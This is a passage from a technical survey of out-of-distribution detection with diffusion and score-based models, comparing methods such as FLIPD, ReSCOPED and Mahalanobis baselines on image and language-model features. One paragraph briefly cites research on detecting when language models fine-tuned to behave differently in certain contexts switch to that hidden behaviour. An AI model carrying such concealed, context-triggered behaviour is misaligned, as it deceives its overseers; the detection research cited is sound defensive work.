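where x_clean is the clean image behind x if x were a noisy one. The first term is the total of the eigenvalues from which EigenScore takes the largest, and the second is the squared score norm that MSMA uses, in its scaled form. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, show that for the exact minimizer of the denoising loss on a finite training set, the sum is simply a weighted average of the squared distances from x to the training points, divided by σ². They also prove that, with the true score on a smooth surface, the estimate differs from k by an amount of order σ². Less noise thus reduces this error, but it leaves fewer training points within reach, so the error from having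 a finite sample grows.

The noise level also sets the scale at which FLIPD measures dimension. Kamkari and colleagues trained a model on points from a hollow doughnut with a circle running through its middle. At low noise, FLIPD gave two dimensions for the doughnut and one for the circle. At high noise, both looked like a one-dimensional ring. On mixtures of 10-, 25- and 50-dimensional Gaussians in a 100-dimensional space, the estimates were off by 1.8 on average and always ranked the points correctly by dimension.

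For photographs, nobody knows the true dimension, and the estimates depend strongly on the network's architecture. With the convolutional networks usual in diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues couldn't find a noise level at which the estimate stabilized. The ranking of images was more reliable. FLIPD's rank correlation with the image's compressed PNG size was 0.82 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for SVHN, so it measures something close to visual complexity. Each image took 0.13 seconds with 50 random directions.

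### Likelihood combined with intrinsic dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* shows how a low-dimensional region can have a high density but almost no probability. It models the learned density as a mixture in which every component has width τ along its surface and a much smaller width δ across it. Each dimension that a component lacks multiplies its peak density by τ/δ. If the OOD component has ten fewer dimensions than the in-distribution one and τ/δ is 100, its peak density gains a factor of 10²⁰. Even if it held only 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability, so that the model would practically never generate images from it, its peak density would still be 100,000 times higher than the in-distribution component's.

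The paper's detector predates FLIPD and requires both a high likelihood and a high dimension. It estimates the dimension by adding weak noise to the image many times and collecting the score vectors, which point back towards the surface. The number of independent directions among them is an estimate of d − k. This method needs more noisy copies than the image has colour values. Kamkari and colleagues later timed an estimator of this kind at 10.8 seconds for a 32 × 32 image.

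The AUROCs below come from one diffusion model per in-distribution dataset. The score norm is the norm of the score at the lowest noise level, and large values count as OOD.

| In-distribution vs OOD | Likelihood | Score norm | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.240 | 0.075 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.064 | 0.883 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.360 | 0.716 | 0.648 |
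| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.120 | 0.996 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.996 | 0.145 | 0.996 |

Adding the dimension improves detection where the likelihood alone fails, without making it worse where the likelihood already works. The reported figures are somewhat optimistic, though, because many pairs of thresholds give the same false positive rate and the paper uses the best pair at each rate. A user without OOD data could not identify that pair.

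The score norms in this table support part of Shoushtari and colleagues' complaint. SVHN images have larger score norms than CIFAR-10 images here, but smaller ones in Shoushtari and colleagues' plot, which sums over many noise levels. The order is also reversed in the rows with 0.075, 0.120 and 0.145, which a two-sided test could at least partly correct.

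## Score matching on the features of pretrained networks: ReSCOPED

Most of the score networks above learned the distribution of pixel values, which depends heavily on contrast, smoothness and resizing as well as on what a picture shows. MULDE avoided this for video by learning the density of features from pretrained networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) introduced ReSCOPED, which applies the ratio T from *SCOPED* to the features of image and language models. The paper also tested a much simpler detector on the same features, and with the largest networks it did about as well as ReSCOPED.

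### The pipeline

ReSCOPED needs a pretrained network, called the backbone, whose weights stay fixed throughout.

1. Run every in-distribution training input through the backbone and keep one feature vector z. For an image, this is the vector in which a vision transformer summarizes the whole picture. For a text, it is the average of the hidden states of all its tokens (words or pieces of words).
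2. Train a diffusion model on these vectors. It is a six-layer network with about 8 million parameters, and training takes two minutes on one graphics card.
3. Compute T, the squared length of the score divided by minus the trace of its Jacobian, at a single noise level, with one Jacobian-vector product for the trace.
4. As in SCOPED, fit a kernel density estimate to the values of T on the training vectors and flag inputs whose T is improbable.

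The noise level is about 0.09 in the main text and 0.099 in the appendix. Barkley and colleagues chose it by trying several levels on SVHN against CelebA, then kept it for every other dataset and backbone. The choice therefore used OOD images, but only from one dataset pair. That pair is also among the reported results, but the overlap hardly matters because ReSCOPED reaches at least 0.999 on it with every backbone.

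Training runs for 150,000 steps with batches of 256 vectors, or about 770 passes over CIFAR-10, so partial memorization is a risk here, as it was with MSMA.

### A Mahalanobis distance without labels

The rival detector fits one Gaussian to the same training vectors. With mean μ and covariance Σ, its detection statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Barkley and colleagues add 10⁻⁴ to the diagonal of Σ so that the inverse exists. Earlier detectors of this kind used class labels to compute a mean for each class and took the distance to the nearest one. Without labels there is only one mean. M is then −2 log p(z) under the fitted Gaussian, up to a constant, so this is the old density test with about the simplest density available.

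The score of the same Gaussian is −Σ⁻¹(z − μ), and its squared length is

‖s(z)‖² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻² (z − μ).

Along a direction with variance v, a deviation y adds y²/v to the Mahalanobis distance and y²/v² to the squared score norm. Outliers A and B from the discussion of MSMA both have M = 25, but their squared score norms are 25 and 2,500.

Adding noise changes the second weight to 1/(v + σ²)². At σ = 0.09, a deviation of a given number of standard deviations counts about 31 times as much along a direction of width 0.09 as along one of width 1. For Gaussian features the trace is the same at every point, so ReSCOPED would be a two-sided test of this differently weighted distance. Summing the squared scaled norms over all noise levels would recover the Mahalanobis weights, by the same integral that linked score norms to the likelihood, but ReSCOPED uses only one level.

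If the features aren't Gaussian, the score network can in principle detect outliers that M misses. Suppose the in-distribution vectors form two equal clusters 40 apart in 1,024 dimensions, each with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and a test vector lies halfway between them but is otherwise typical. Its M is about 1,023, which is within the in-distribution range of 1,024 ± 45, so the single-Gaussian test doesn't flag it. In-distribution vectors have T = 1 ± 0.04. With the exact score and negligible noise, T is 1.64 at the midpoint, where the log-density curves upwards along the line between the clusters, and about 1.4 slightly to either side, where the score has a large norm. A trained network would have to extrapolate in this region, because no training vectors lie between the clusters.

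### Results on images

The full study covers 59 combinations of a backbone and a detection task, 51 with images and eight with text. The main image backbones are three generations of DINO, networks that learned image features without labels. The third, DINOv3, comes in small, base and large sizes (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). Another ViT-B was trained as a classifier. For the small-image tests, Barkley and colleagues resized all images the same way, as in DiffPath's final version.

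The table gives AUROCs for the two most informative pairs and the average over the nine pairs used for SCOPED.

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, ReSCOPED | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED | Average, Mahalanobis | Average, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 0.761 | 0.683 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.829 | 0.698 | 0.952 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 0.953 |
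| DINOv3 ViT-S | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.986 |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Classifier ViT-B | 0.942 | 0.885 | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.978 | 0.958 |

(The published average for Mahalanobis with the classifier is 0.989, but its nine AUROCs average 0.978.)

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, SCOPED scored 0.477 on pixels, MSMA scored 0.615, and ReSCOPED scores 0.969. With the datasets swapped, ReSCOPED scores 0.943, compared with 0.635 for EigenScore with fixed settings. Fort and colleagues argued in 2021 that strong near-OOD detection requires fine-tuning a large vision transformer on labelled in-distribution data. ReSCOPED comes close to the fine-tuned networks' results without using any labels for the CIFAR images.

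The comparison with pixel detectors isn't a fair test of the detectors themselves, though, because the backbone was trained on a huge outside collection of images that may well have included the OOD classes.

Larger backbones don't improve detection on every pair. From the small to the large DINOv3, both detectors gain more than 0.1 on CIFAR-100 but lose a little on SVHN. The pair on which pixel likelihoods failed badly is now the harder of the two for DINOv1 and DINOv2.

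Across these nine pairs and six backbones, ReSCOPED has the higher AUROC in only one of 54 comparisons, by 0.001. The ranking of the two detectors therefore hardly changes here, although Barkley and colleagues write that it can vary by dataset with weaker backbones.

They do trade places on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, tested against the near-OOD sets SSB-hard and NINCO.

| DINOv3 backbone | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | ReSCOPED minus Mahalanobis |
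|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.707 | 0.614 | −0.093 |
| ViT-B | 0.797 | 0.834 | +0.037 |
| ViT-L | 0.887 | 0.882 | −0.005 |

Barkley and colleagues describe this as a gap that shrinks from 0.093 to 0.037 to 0.005. Its size does shrink, but its sign changes twice, so three points from one family of networks are weak evidence for a trend. They are still useful because these tests are far from saturated, whereas on the nine small-image pairs both averages were approaching 1 and could hardly have stayed far apart.

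### Results on text

CLINC150 contains short requests to a digital assistant in 150 categories, and the OOD examples are requests that fit none of them. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and the OOD texts come from other collections. Barkley and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018, and three sizes of the more recent Qwen3.

| Backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
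|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

With BERT, ReSCOPED beats Mahalanobis by 0.024 on CLINC150 but trails it by 0.163 on SST. With Qwen3-4B, the two are practically equal on both datasets. On CLINC150, both methods improve with the larger model and beat the best fine-tuned BERT detector in the comparison (0.821). On SST, the gap closes because ReSCOPED catches up, but Mahalanobis with BERT features is still better than any method with Qwen3-4B.

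The weighting by variance may explain why ReSCOPED did so badly on SST. A different collection of texts probably shifts the average feature vector along high-variance directions, such as topic and style. The Mahalanobis distance counts that shift fully, but a score norm at a low noise level gives most weight to low-variance directions. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the problem disappears with Qwen3-4B. A simple way to check it would be to try a higher noise level on SST.

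### Reading the tie

The tie is strong evidence that the features, rather than the score network, account for most of the improvement over pixel detectors. A mixture of 50 Gaussians fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels had an AUROC of 0.23 on SVHN, while a single Gaussian fitted to DINOv3 ViT-L features had 0.983. The single Gaussian requires only a mean and a covariance, so anyone proposing a score-based detector on such features has to show that it beats this baseline.

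The detectors could tie even if strong features aren't Gaussian, because a badly fitting density will still flag OOD images that are far enough away. Barkley and colleagues found that as DINOv3 grew, the distances of CIFAR-10 images spread out more, but those of the OOD images from CIFAR-100 moved out even further. The two detectors may also reject different inputs despite their equal AUROCs. If so, combining them could beat either one, and testing this would take little compute because both use the same vectors.

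ReSCOPED is also a narrow test of score matching, because it reduces the learned score to one ratio at one noise level and uses a small network. Score norms at ten noise levels, as in MSMA, or a log-density, as in MULDE, could do better on the same features. MULDE beat MSMA on video features, so the choice of statistic can matter there.

### Likelihoods on the same kind of features

Two groups had already tested the log-density on image features in 2025. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues trained a diffusion model on feature vectors from ImageNet and computed each test vector's likelihood by following the probability flow path to noise. When images were first passed through a CIFAR-10 classifier, the method correctly gave CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than SVHN images.

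Their main tests compare ImageNet with four OOD collections. The label-free baselines are the distance to the nearest training vectors and the "residual", which measures how far a vector lies outside the subspace that contains most of the training data's variation. The AUROCs below are averages over the four collections.

| Backbone | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
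| MAE (no labels) | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO (no labels) | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| ViT classifier | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.952 |
| ResNet50d classifier | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.832 |

No detector does well with MAE, which learned its features by filling in hidden parts of images. The diffusion likelihood even ranks one collection, of plants and animals, in the wrong order (0.414). The best and worst backbones differ by about 0.3, while the detectors on any one backbone differ by at most 0.065. Ding and colleagues drew the same conclusion about backbones that Barkley and colleagues later drew from a different statistic.

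They also found a near tie with the Mahalanobis distance when they allowed class labels. On the ViT classifier's features, a diffusion model given the predicted class averaged 0.964, and the class-based Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.960. On features from ResNet50d, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.042 higher. ResNet50d's vectors have 2,048 entries, compared with the ViT's 768, and Ding and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model needs more capacity to model them. Among diffusion models trained on DINOv2 features with different settings, those that fitted new in-distribution vectors better also detected OOD images better.

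Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a reason the choice of feature space matters so much. The best ranking of inputs uses the ratio of the OOD density to the in-distribution density. If the OOD density is constant, this ratio depends only on the in-distribution density, so rejecting low-density inputs is optimal. But a density that is constant in one set of coordinates usually isn't in another. A likelihood detector therefore relies on the implicit assumption that OOD inputs are spread roughly evenly through the space in which it works, which is clearly false for images of house numbers in pixel space.

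Järve and colleagues tested the diffusion likelihood on features from small classifiers trained on the in-distribution data. It worked on CIFAR-10 but failed on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD tests it scored 0.873, against 0.692 for a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. On ImageNet-200 it scored 0.522, against 0.709 for the same Gaussian. Nearest neighbours did better than both methods on both datasets, with 0.906 on CIFAR-10 and 0.816 on ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model had too little capacity or training on ImageNet-200. Whatever the cause, a more flexible density model can do much worse than a Gaussian when it fits poorly.

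### Direction and location in feature space

In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) applied a small diffusion model to features before either group did, to find unfamiliar objects within a photograph. Their detector, DOoD, takes a feature vector for each patch of the image from a network that labels every pixel. It adds noise to the vector, estimates the score and compares the direction of the estimate with that of the added noise. It marks the patch as OOD if the directions don't match.

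The directional error uses the direction of the score, which a norm discards, and it needs no examples of anomalies. Galesso and colleagues report that it consistently beat the usual squared error. They also process each patch on its own, because a diffusion model with access to neighbouring patches used them to restore anomalous patches too, which made the anomalies harder to detect.

The features can also come from the diffusion model itself. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the network's intermediate features are during denoising. It reports an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest competitors, and the best results on near-OOD tests. If this holds up, good near-OOD detection doesn't require a separate backbone.

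In robotics, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) trains a relative of a diffusion model on compressed DINOv2 features from successful demonstrations. The model learns which features should follow, given recent images and the robot's commands. It can therefore treat a scene as abnormal because of what the robot just did, even if the same scene would be ordinary at another moment.

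### One noise level for many backbones

Barkley and colleagues repeated their tests over a range of noise levels for all 59 combinations. After putting the AUROC curves on a common scale, they found a broad plateau of good levels, centred near the fifth step of the noise schedule, for both images and text. The level chosen on SVHN against CelebA falls within this plateau. They suggest that weaker noise leaves the detector sensitive to unimportant detail, while stronger noise removes the structure it needs. They don't claim that the plateau is universal.

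SCOPED on pixels lacked this stability. A level that works for many datasets would remove one of the main obstacles to using these detectors without OOD data.

Preprocessing may partly explain the agreement between backbones. The diffusion model normalizes the features with statistics from the in-distribution training set, so a given σ should be a similar fraction of the typical spread for every backbone. Some breadth in the range of σ is also expected, because in the Gaussian case a direction of width τ contributes at least half of its maximum to the scaled score norm for any σ between 0.27τ and 3.7τ, a 14-fold range. The 59 combinations also share a few backbones and datasets, and all eight for text come from four models and two tasks.

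### Checking a prompt before the model answers

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and this produces the hidden states that ReSCOPED uses. Barkley and colleagues propose running the detector at that point to refuse an unsuitable prompt or send it to another system. With Qwen3-4B, whose feature vectors have 2,560 entries, the check adds about 5.4 milliseconds on one Nvidia 4090 graphics card.

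The filter can also run after every token, on the average of the hidden states so far. One example from CLINC150 compares an in-distribution request with an OOD one, using the 99th percentile of the in-distribution values as the threshold. The statistic was unstable for the first few tokens, then settled below the threshold for the in-distribution request and stayed mostly above it for the OOD one. Two requests are too few to estimate how many OOD requests the filter would catch. If the statistic were Gaussian with equal variance on both groups, a filter with an AUROC of 0.900 would catch only about 30% of OOD requests at that threshold.

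A Mahalanobis filter would have nearly the same AUROC. Its inverse covariance matrix has about 6.6 million entries, close to the size of the diffusion model, but the filter needs no gradient-descent training and no derivatives at test time.

Both filters could respond to text length rather than to anomalies. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several detectors on language-model features and found that text length inflated some results. One detector's AUROC on spam messages fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the normal and anomalous texts had similar lengths. Averaging hidden states over tokens could also make the features depend on length. If the hidden states varied independently, an average of five would have twice the standard deviation of an average of 20. Barkley and colleagues report no length-matched results, and film reviews may well differ in length from the texts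 in other collections.

Saghir also found Mahalanobis-type distances that ranked inputs backwards. With nine measurements of how Qwen3-0.6B's hidden states change from layer to layer, a classifier trained on labels separated hateful from ordinary tweets with an AUROC of 0.644, but the distance had 0.444. For any group of inputs with mean ν and covariance C,

E[M] = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C).

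The hateful tweets had a mean farther from the reference, but they also varied less, which lowered their average distance more than the shifted mean raised it. Smooth images cause the same problem. With 2,560 features, a group with 10% less spread than the reference data in every direction has a larger average distance only if its mean is more than about 22 standard deviations away. Saghir's nine measurements are very different from averaged hidden states, and the reversal appeared only on some datasets, so the result doesn't apply directly to Qwen3-4B on CLINC150. A two-sided test would help only if the tighter group's distances were rare among the reference data.

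Averaging token features also loses information that a single unusual token might carry. *AP-OOD* (2026) replaces the average with learned attention-based pooling and reports better detection for models that summarize or translate text.

### Larger score models of activations

People have also fitted density models to the internal activations of language models for other purposes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tries to detect when a model fine-tuned to behave differently in certain contexts switches to its unusual behaviour. One of its detectors uses features from a normalizing flow, which is a likelihood model rather than a score network, trained on activations.

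Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion single-token activations from Llama language models. "Steering" a language model means adding a vector to its activations to change what it writes, which can push the activations into regions that never occur naturally. To repair steered activations, the researchers added noise to them and then denoised them. This produced more fluent text for the same strength of steering.

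Their networks contain the score, although training uses a different target. The noisy activation is z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, and the network learns to predict u = ε − z₀. Since z_t + (1 − t)u = ε, the score at noise setting t is

s(z_t) = −( z_t + (1 − t)u )/t.

One could therefore compute ReSCOPED's ratio from these networks without training another one. They are far larger than ReSCOPED's, with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters. For the smaller Llama model, the distance between the distributions of generated and real activations fell from 0.68 to 0.53 as the network grew, while a perfect model would get about 0.22. Those activations come from general web text, which is much more varied than requests to an assistant, so an 8-million-parameter network may be enough for CLINC150. Luo and colleagues did not test OOD detection, and nobody has yet shown whether a score model this large would outperform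 the Mahalanobis distance.

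## What the cases have in common and where they differ

All the detectors in the table below use a network that learned to remove noise or to estimate how much noise an input contains. The column on OOD data matters because a detector whose settings depended on known OOD data may do worse on anomalies its developers never saw.

| Detector | Quantity taken from the network | Training data of the network | Noise levels | OOD data in the choice of settings | Cost per input |
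|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | Score norms | In-distribution images | 10 | No | 10 forward passes |
| MULDE | Log-density | Features of normal video | 16 | Yes, for the weight β | 16 passes of a small network, plus the features |
| DDPM-OOD | Distances to reconstructions | In-distribution images | 100 starting depths | Unclear | 5,050 forward passes |
| LMD | Distances to inpaintings | In-distribution images | The whole diffusion process | Unclear | About 10,000 forward passes |
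| DTE | Estimated noise level | In-distribution table rows or features | No noise added to the input | Yes, for bins and learning rate | 1 forward pass |
| DiffPath-6D | Sums over noise predictions and their changes | CelebA or ImageNet | 10 steps | Probably | 10 forward passes, in sequence |
| SCOPED | Ratio of squared score norm to curvature, with a sign | CelebA | 2 | Indirectly | 2 forward passes, 2 Jacobian-vector products |
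| EigenScore | Leading eigenvalues of the posterior covariance | In-distribution images | 5 | Yes, for each pair | 600 forward passes per round |
| ReSCOPED | The same ratio, without the sign | In-distribution features | 1 | Yes, from one pair | 1 forward pass, 1 Jacobian-vector product, plus the features |

"Unclear" means that the developers compared several distances, or several ways of combining them, on their test pairs. For DiffPath, Heng and colleagues searched over the number of mixture components and the type of covariance without stating how they chose the final settings. *SCOPED* describes this search as a sweep on OOD benchmarks. SCOPED's developers chose its noise levels from in-distribution data, but they adopted the CelebA network partly because it had done well in earlier OOD tests.

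### Accuracy on nine pairs

SCOPED reports AUROCs for nine dataset pairs made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. All the figures except SCOPED's own come from Heng and colleagues, who re-ran MSMA, DDPM-OOD and LMD from public code. The table below averages the AUROCs by in-distribution dataset. Density of States and the typicality test use Glow, not a diffusion model.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 in-distribution | SVHN in-distribution | CelebA in-distribution | All nine pairs | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 |
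|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 0.857 | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.615 |
| Density of States | 0.840 | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.928 | 0.571 |
| DiffPath | 0.799 | 0.957 | 0.999 | 0.918 | 0.590 |
| SCOPED | 0.744 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.892 | 0.477 |
| LMD | 0.718 | 0.897 | 0.989 | 0.868 | 0.604 |
| Typicality test | 0.755 | 0.978 | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.548 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.528 | 0.961 | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.536 |
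| Diffusion likelihood | 0.395 | 0.994 | 0.568 | 0.652 | 0.521 |

When SVHN is the in-distribution dataset, nearly every method works, and the plain likelihood works best. The ranking of the methods comes from the other two columns.

The order of the top three depends on a single pair of datasets. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, MSMA scores 1.000, Density of States 0.995 and DiffPath 0.897. Without this pair, all three averages lie between 0.919 and 0.921. MSMA is very sensitive to image processing, so its perfect score may partly reflect how the code shrank the face photographs, but I know of no test of this.

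MSMA also uses a separate network for each in-distribution dataset, while DiffPath uses the CelebA network throughout. Heng and colleagues also ran DiffPath with CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, which allows a closer comparison. When the network matches the in-distribution dataset, DiffPath averages 0.992 on the SVHN pairs and 0.999 on the CelebA pairs, both above MSMA. It averages only 0.676 on the CIFAR-10 pairs because it fails to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA (0.484). This brings its average over all nine pairs to 0.889, lower than with the CelebA network alone.

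With five steps instead of ten, DiffPath still averages 0.920 on these pairs, and SCOPED needs only slightly fewer forward passes than DiffPath.

DDPM-OOD should probably rank higher. Graham and colleagues' original tests cover six of the nine pairs, and DDPM-OOD's average AUROC on those six is 0.940, the same as SCOPED's. In the re-run, its average on the same pairs is 0.736.

Published averages also cover different sets of pairs. Adding Heng and colleagues' three Textures pairs raises MSMA's average to 0.945 and DiffPath's to 0.931. LMD's original average of 0.907 covers a different set of twelve pairs, some of which use images of handwritten characters.

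EigenScore's tuned results don't belong in this comparison because the tuning used OOD images. With the same settings for every pair, EigenScore averages 0.919 on the nine pairs, about the same as DiffPath. But Shoushtari and colleagues trained their own networks, and in their experiments DDPM-OOD averages 0.886 on these pairs, 0.144 higher than in the other run. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

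On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, every pixel-space diffusion method in SCOPED's comparison scores between 0.477 and 0.615 in its standard form. Averaging over nine pairs mostly hides this failure. The main exception among pixel-space detectors is EigenScore, which scores 0.869 with fixed settings. Using features from pretrained networks helps far more than changing the statistic.

### Density of States and the two-sided test

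Density of States fits a density to several statistics of a Glow model, which is MSMA's procedure with different inputs. The typicality test also uses Glow and flags values both above and below the normal range, but its only statistic is the log-likelihood. It averages 0.832, compared with 0.928 for Density of States.

MSMA's success may therefore come more from fitting a density to several numbers than from the score itself. A fair test would give MSMA and Density of States networks of similar size and the same auxiliary density model. However, DDPM-OOD clearly outperformed Density of States in Graham and colleagues' medical tests.

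One reason to fit a density is that the theory rarely fixes the direction of the difference. Heng and colleagues note that their theorem implies only that the score norms differ between two datasets, without implying which is larger. (Even that much needs the two datasets' own scores.)

A simple model shows what a two-sided test costs and gains. Suppose that the detection statistic is Gaussian with the same variance on both datasets, and that flagging large values gives an AUROC of a. Let t be an in-distribution value and u an OOD value, both measured from the in-distribution mean. The OOD input is farther from the mean when u − t and u + t have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability a, so the two-sided AUROC is

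a² + (1 − a)².

Under the formula, an AUROC of 0.98 falls only slightly, to 0.96, while one of 0.09 rises to 0.84. The average of the nine results for the diffusion likelihood rises from 0.652 to about 0.78. This is only a rough estimate, because real statistics aren't Gaussian with equal variances, but it supports the earlier explanation that much of the improvement over plain likelihood comes from testing both sides.

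Using a two-sided test hurts much more when the separation is weak. A one-sided AUROC of 0.59 falls to 0.52, so on near-OOD pairs the two-sided test loses most of the little signal there is. It also fails when the OOD values lie inside the normal range, as they did for DiffPath's ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

A one-sided correction can fix detection for one in-distribution dataset and make it fail for another. Input Complexity adjusts the likelihood by how much an ordinary compressor shrinks the image. With a diffusion model, this raises the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.921 when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset and SVHN is the out-of-distribution one, but lowers it from 0.990 to 0.080 when SVHN is the in-distribution dataset.

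A density over several numbers can also detect unusual combinations. Suppose that two standardized score norms have a correlation of 0.95 on in-distribution data, as neighbouring noise levels might. An input with values of 1 and −1 is ordinary on each norm, and the two values average to zero. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, while the in-distribution average is 2. A joint Gaussian would therefore flag this input, which a detector that adds up the norms would miss.

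### A change of coordinates

In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, Le Lan and Dinh propose a principle: with unlimited data and a perfect model, an invertible change of coordinates shouldn't change which inputs count as anomalies. Densities violate it. If z = f(x) and f is increasing, the density of z is p(x)/f′(x). Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to z gives the new score:

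s(z) = ( s(x) − f″(x)/f′(x) ) / f′(x).

The score therefore changes in two ways. The division by f′ stretches it, and the subtracted term can cancel it or reverse its direction.

Suppose a picture's average brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so dark pictures are rare. The table gives the density and the score for a dark picture and a bright one under three choices of coordinate.

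| Coordinate | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Score at x = 0.1 | Score at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | 10 | 1.1 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | −5,000 | −0.76 |

The dark picture has the lower density in the first coordinate and by far the higher density in the third. With x², the distribution is uniform, so the noise-free score is zero everywhere and no detector based on it could work. Squaring is an ordinary operation, since image files store roughly the square root of the light intensity.

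The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Under weak assumptions, an invertible map can turn any distribution into a uniform one, where density and typicality both fail. Changing a single coordinate can also give every point almost any desired density. Fixing the distribution in advance, for example by making the features Gaussian, doesn't help. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions, a continuous map can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then rotates points around the midpoint between the inlier and the outlier. The rotation is half a turn at their distance from the midpoint and falls to zero farther out.

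Added noise doesn't remove the objection, because noise that is Gaussian in x isn't Gaussian in x². But the noise does give the detector a fixed measure of distance, which a density alone lacks. Le Lan and Dinh's example of a failure shows the difference. Of the 15,625 pixels they generated, about one in 1,000 is white and almost all the others are near-black. The near-black pixels are spread across 1,000 times as much of the colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model would accept the white pixels and flag one or two dark grey ones that a viewer would barely notice.

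The white pixels are a small local mode far from the rest of the data. The earlier formula for such modes implies that the near-black pixels dominate there once the noise exceeds about 117 on a scale of 0 to 255. The score then points strongly from white towards black, so a detector with a wide enough noise level could flag the white pixels. This would work because distance between colour values happens to agree with human judgement here.

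Le Lan and Dinh suggest using the ratio between the in-distribution density and a background density that describes the expected anomalies. Both change by the same factor under a change of coordinates, so the ratio stays the same. For scores, the corresponding quantity is the difference between two score vectors, in which the f″/f′ terms cancel. The division by f′ remains, though, so the length of the difference still depends on the coordinates.

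A ratio also requires a guess about the background. Input Complexity in effect uses the compressor as its background model, and its two results on SVHN show how much performance depends on that guess. The likelihood-ratio detector reported to score 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN scored 0.064 on the same pair when applied to Glow.

The objection means that the choice of pixels or features is an assumption about anomalies, and that a better density model can't make up for a bad choice. This is true even though nobody picks coordinates to defeat a detector in practice.

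### Impossibility and estimation error

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant.

Splitting the in-distribution data at the median of any continuous-valued detection statistic shows why. Suppose the OOD distribution consists only of the half that looks more normal. A random in-distribution input comes from that same half with probability ½, in which case the detector is at chance. Otherwise, the in-distribution input always looks more anomalous than the OOD input, so the AUROC is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 0.25. If the OOD distribution is the other half, the AUROC is 0.75, and the average of the two is 0.5, which is chance.

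By the strict definition, a sample from the more ordinary half of CIFAR-10 is OOD, though nobody would want a detector to flag it. Every detector therefore needs an assumption about which anomalies matter, and its statistic determines that assumption. MSMA, for example, assumes that relevant OOD inputs change the pattern of score norms. The nine pairs test such assumptions only narrowly, because eight involve house numbers or faces.

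The same paper attributes the known failures of generative models to estimation error. This argument depends on the assumption that the in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap. If no house number could come from the CIFAR-10 distribution, the true density at SVHN's house-number images is zero, and a model that assigns them a high density must be wrong.

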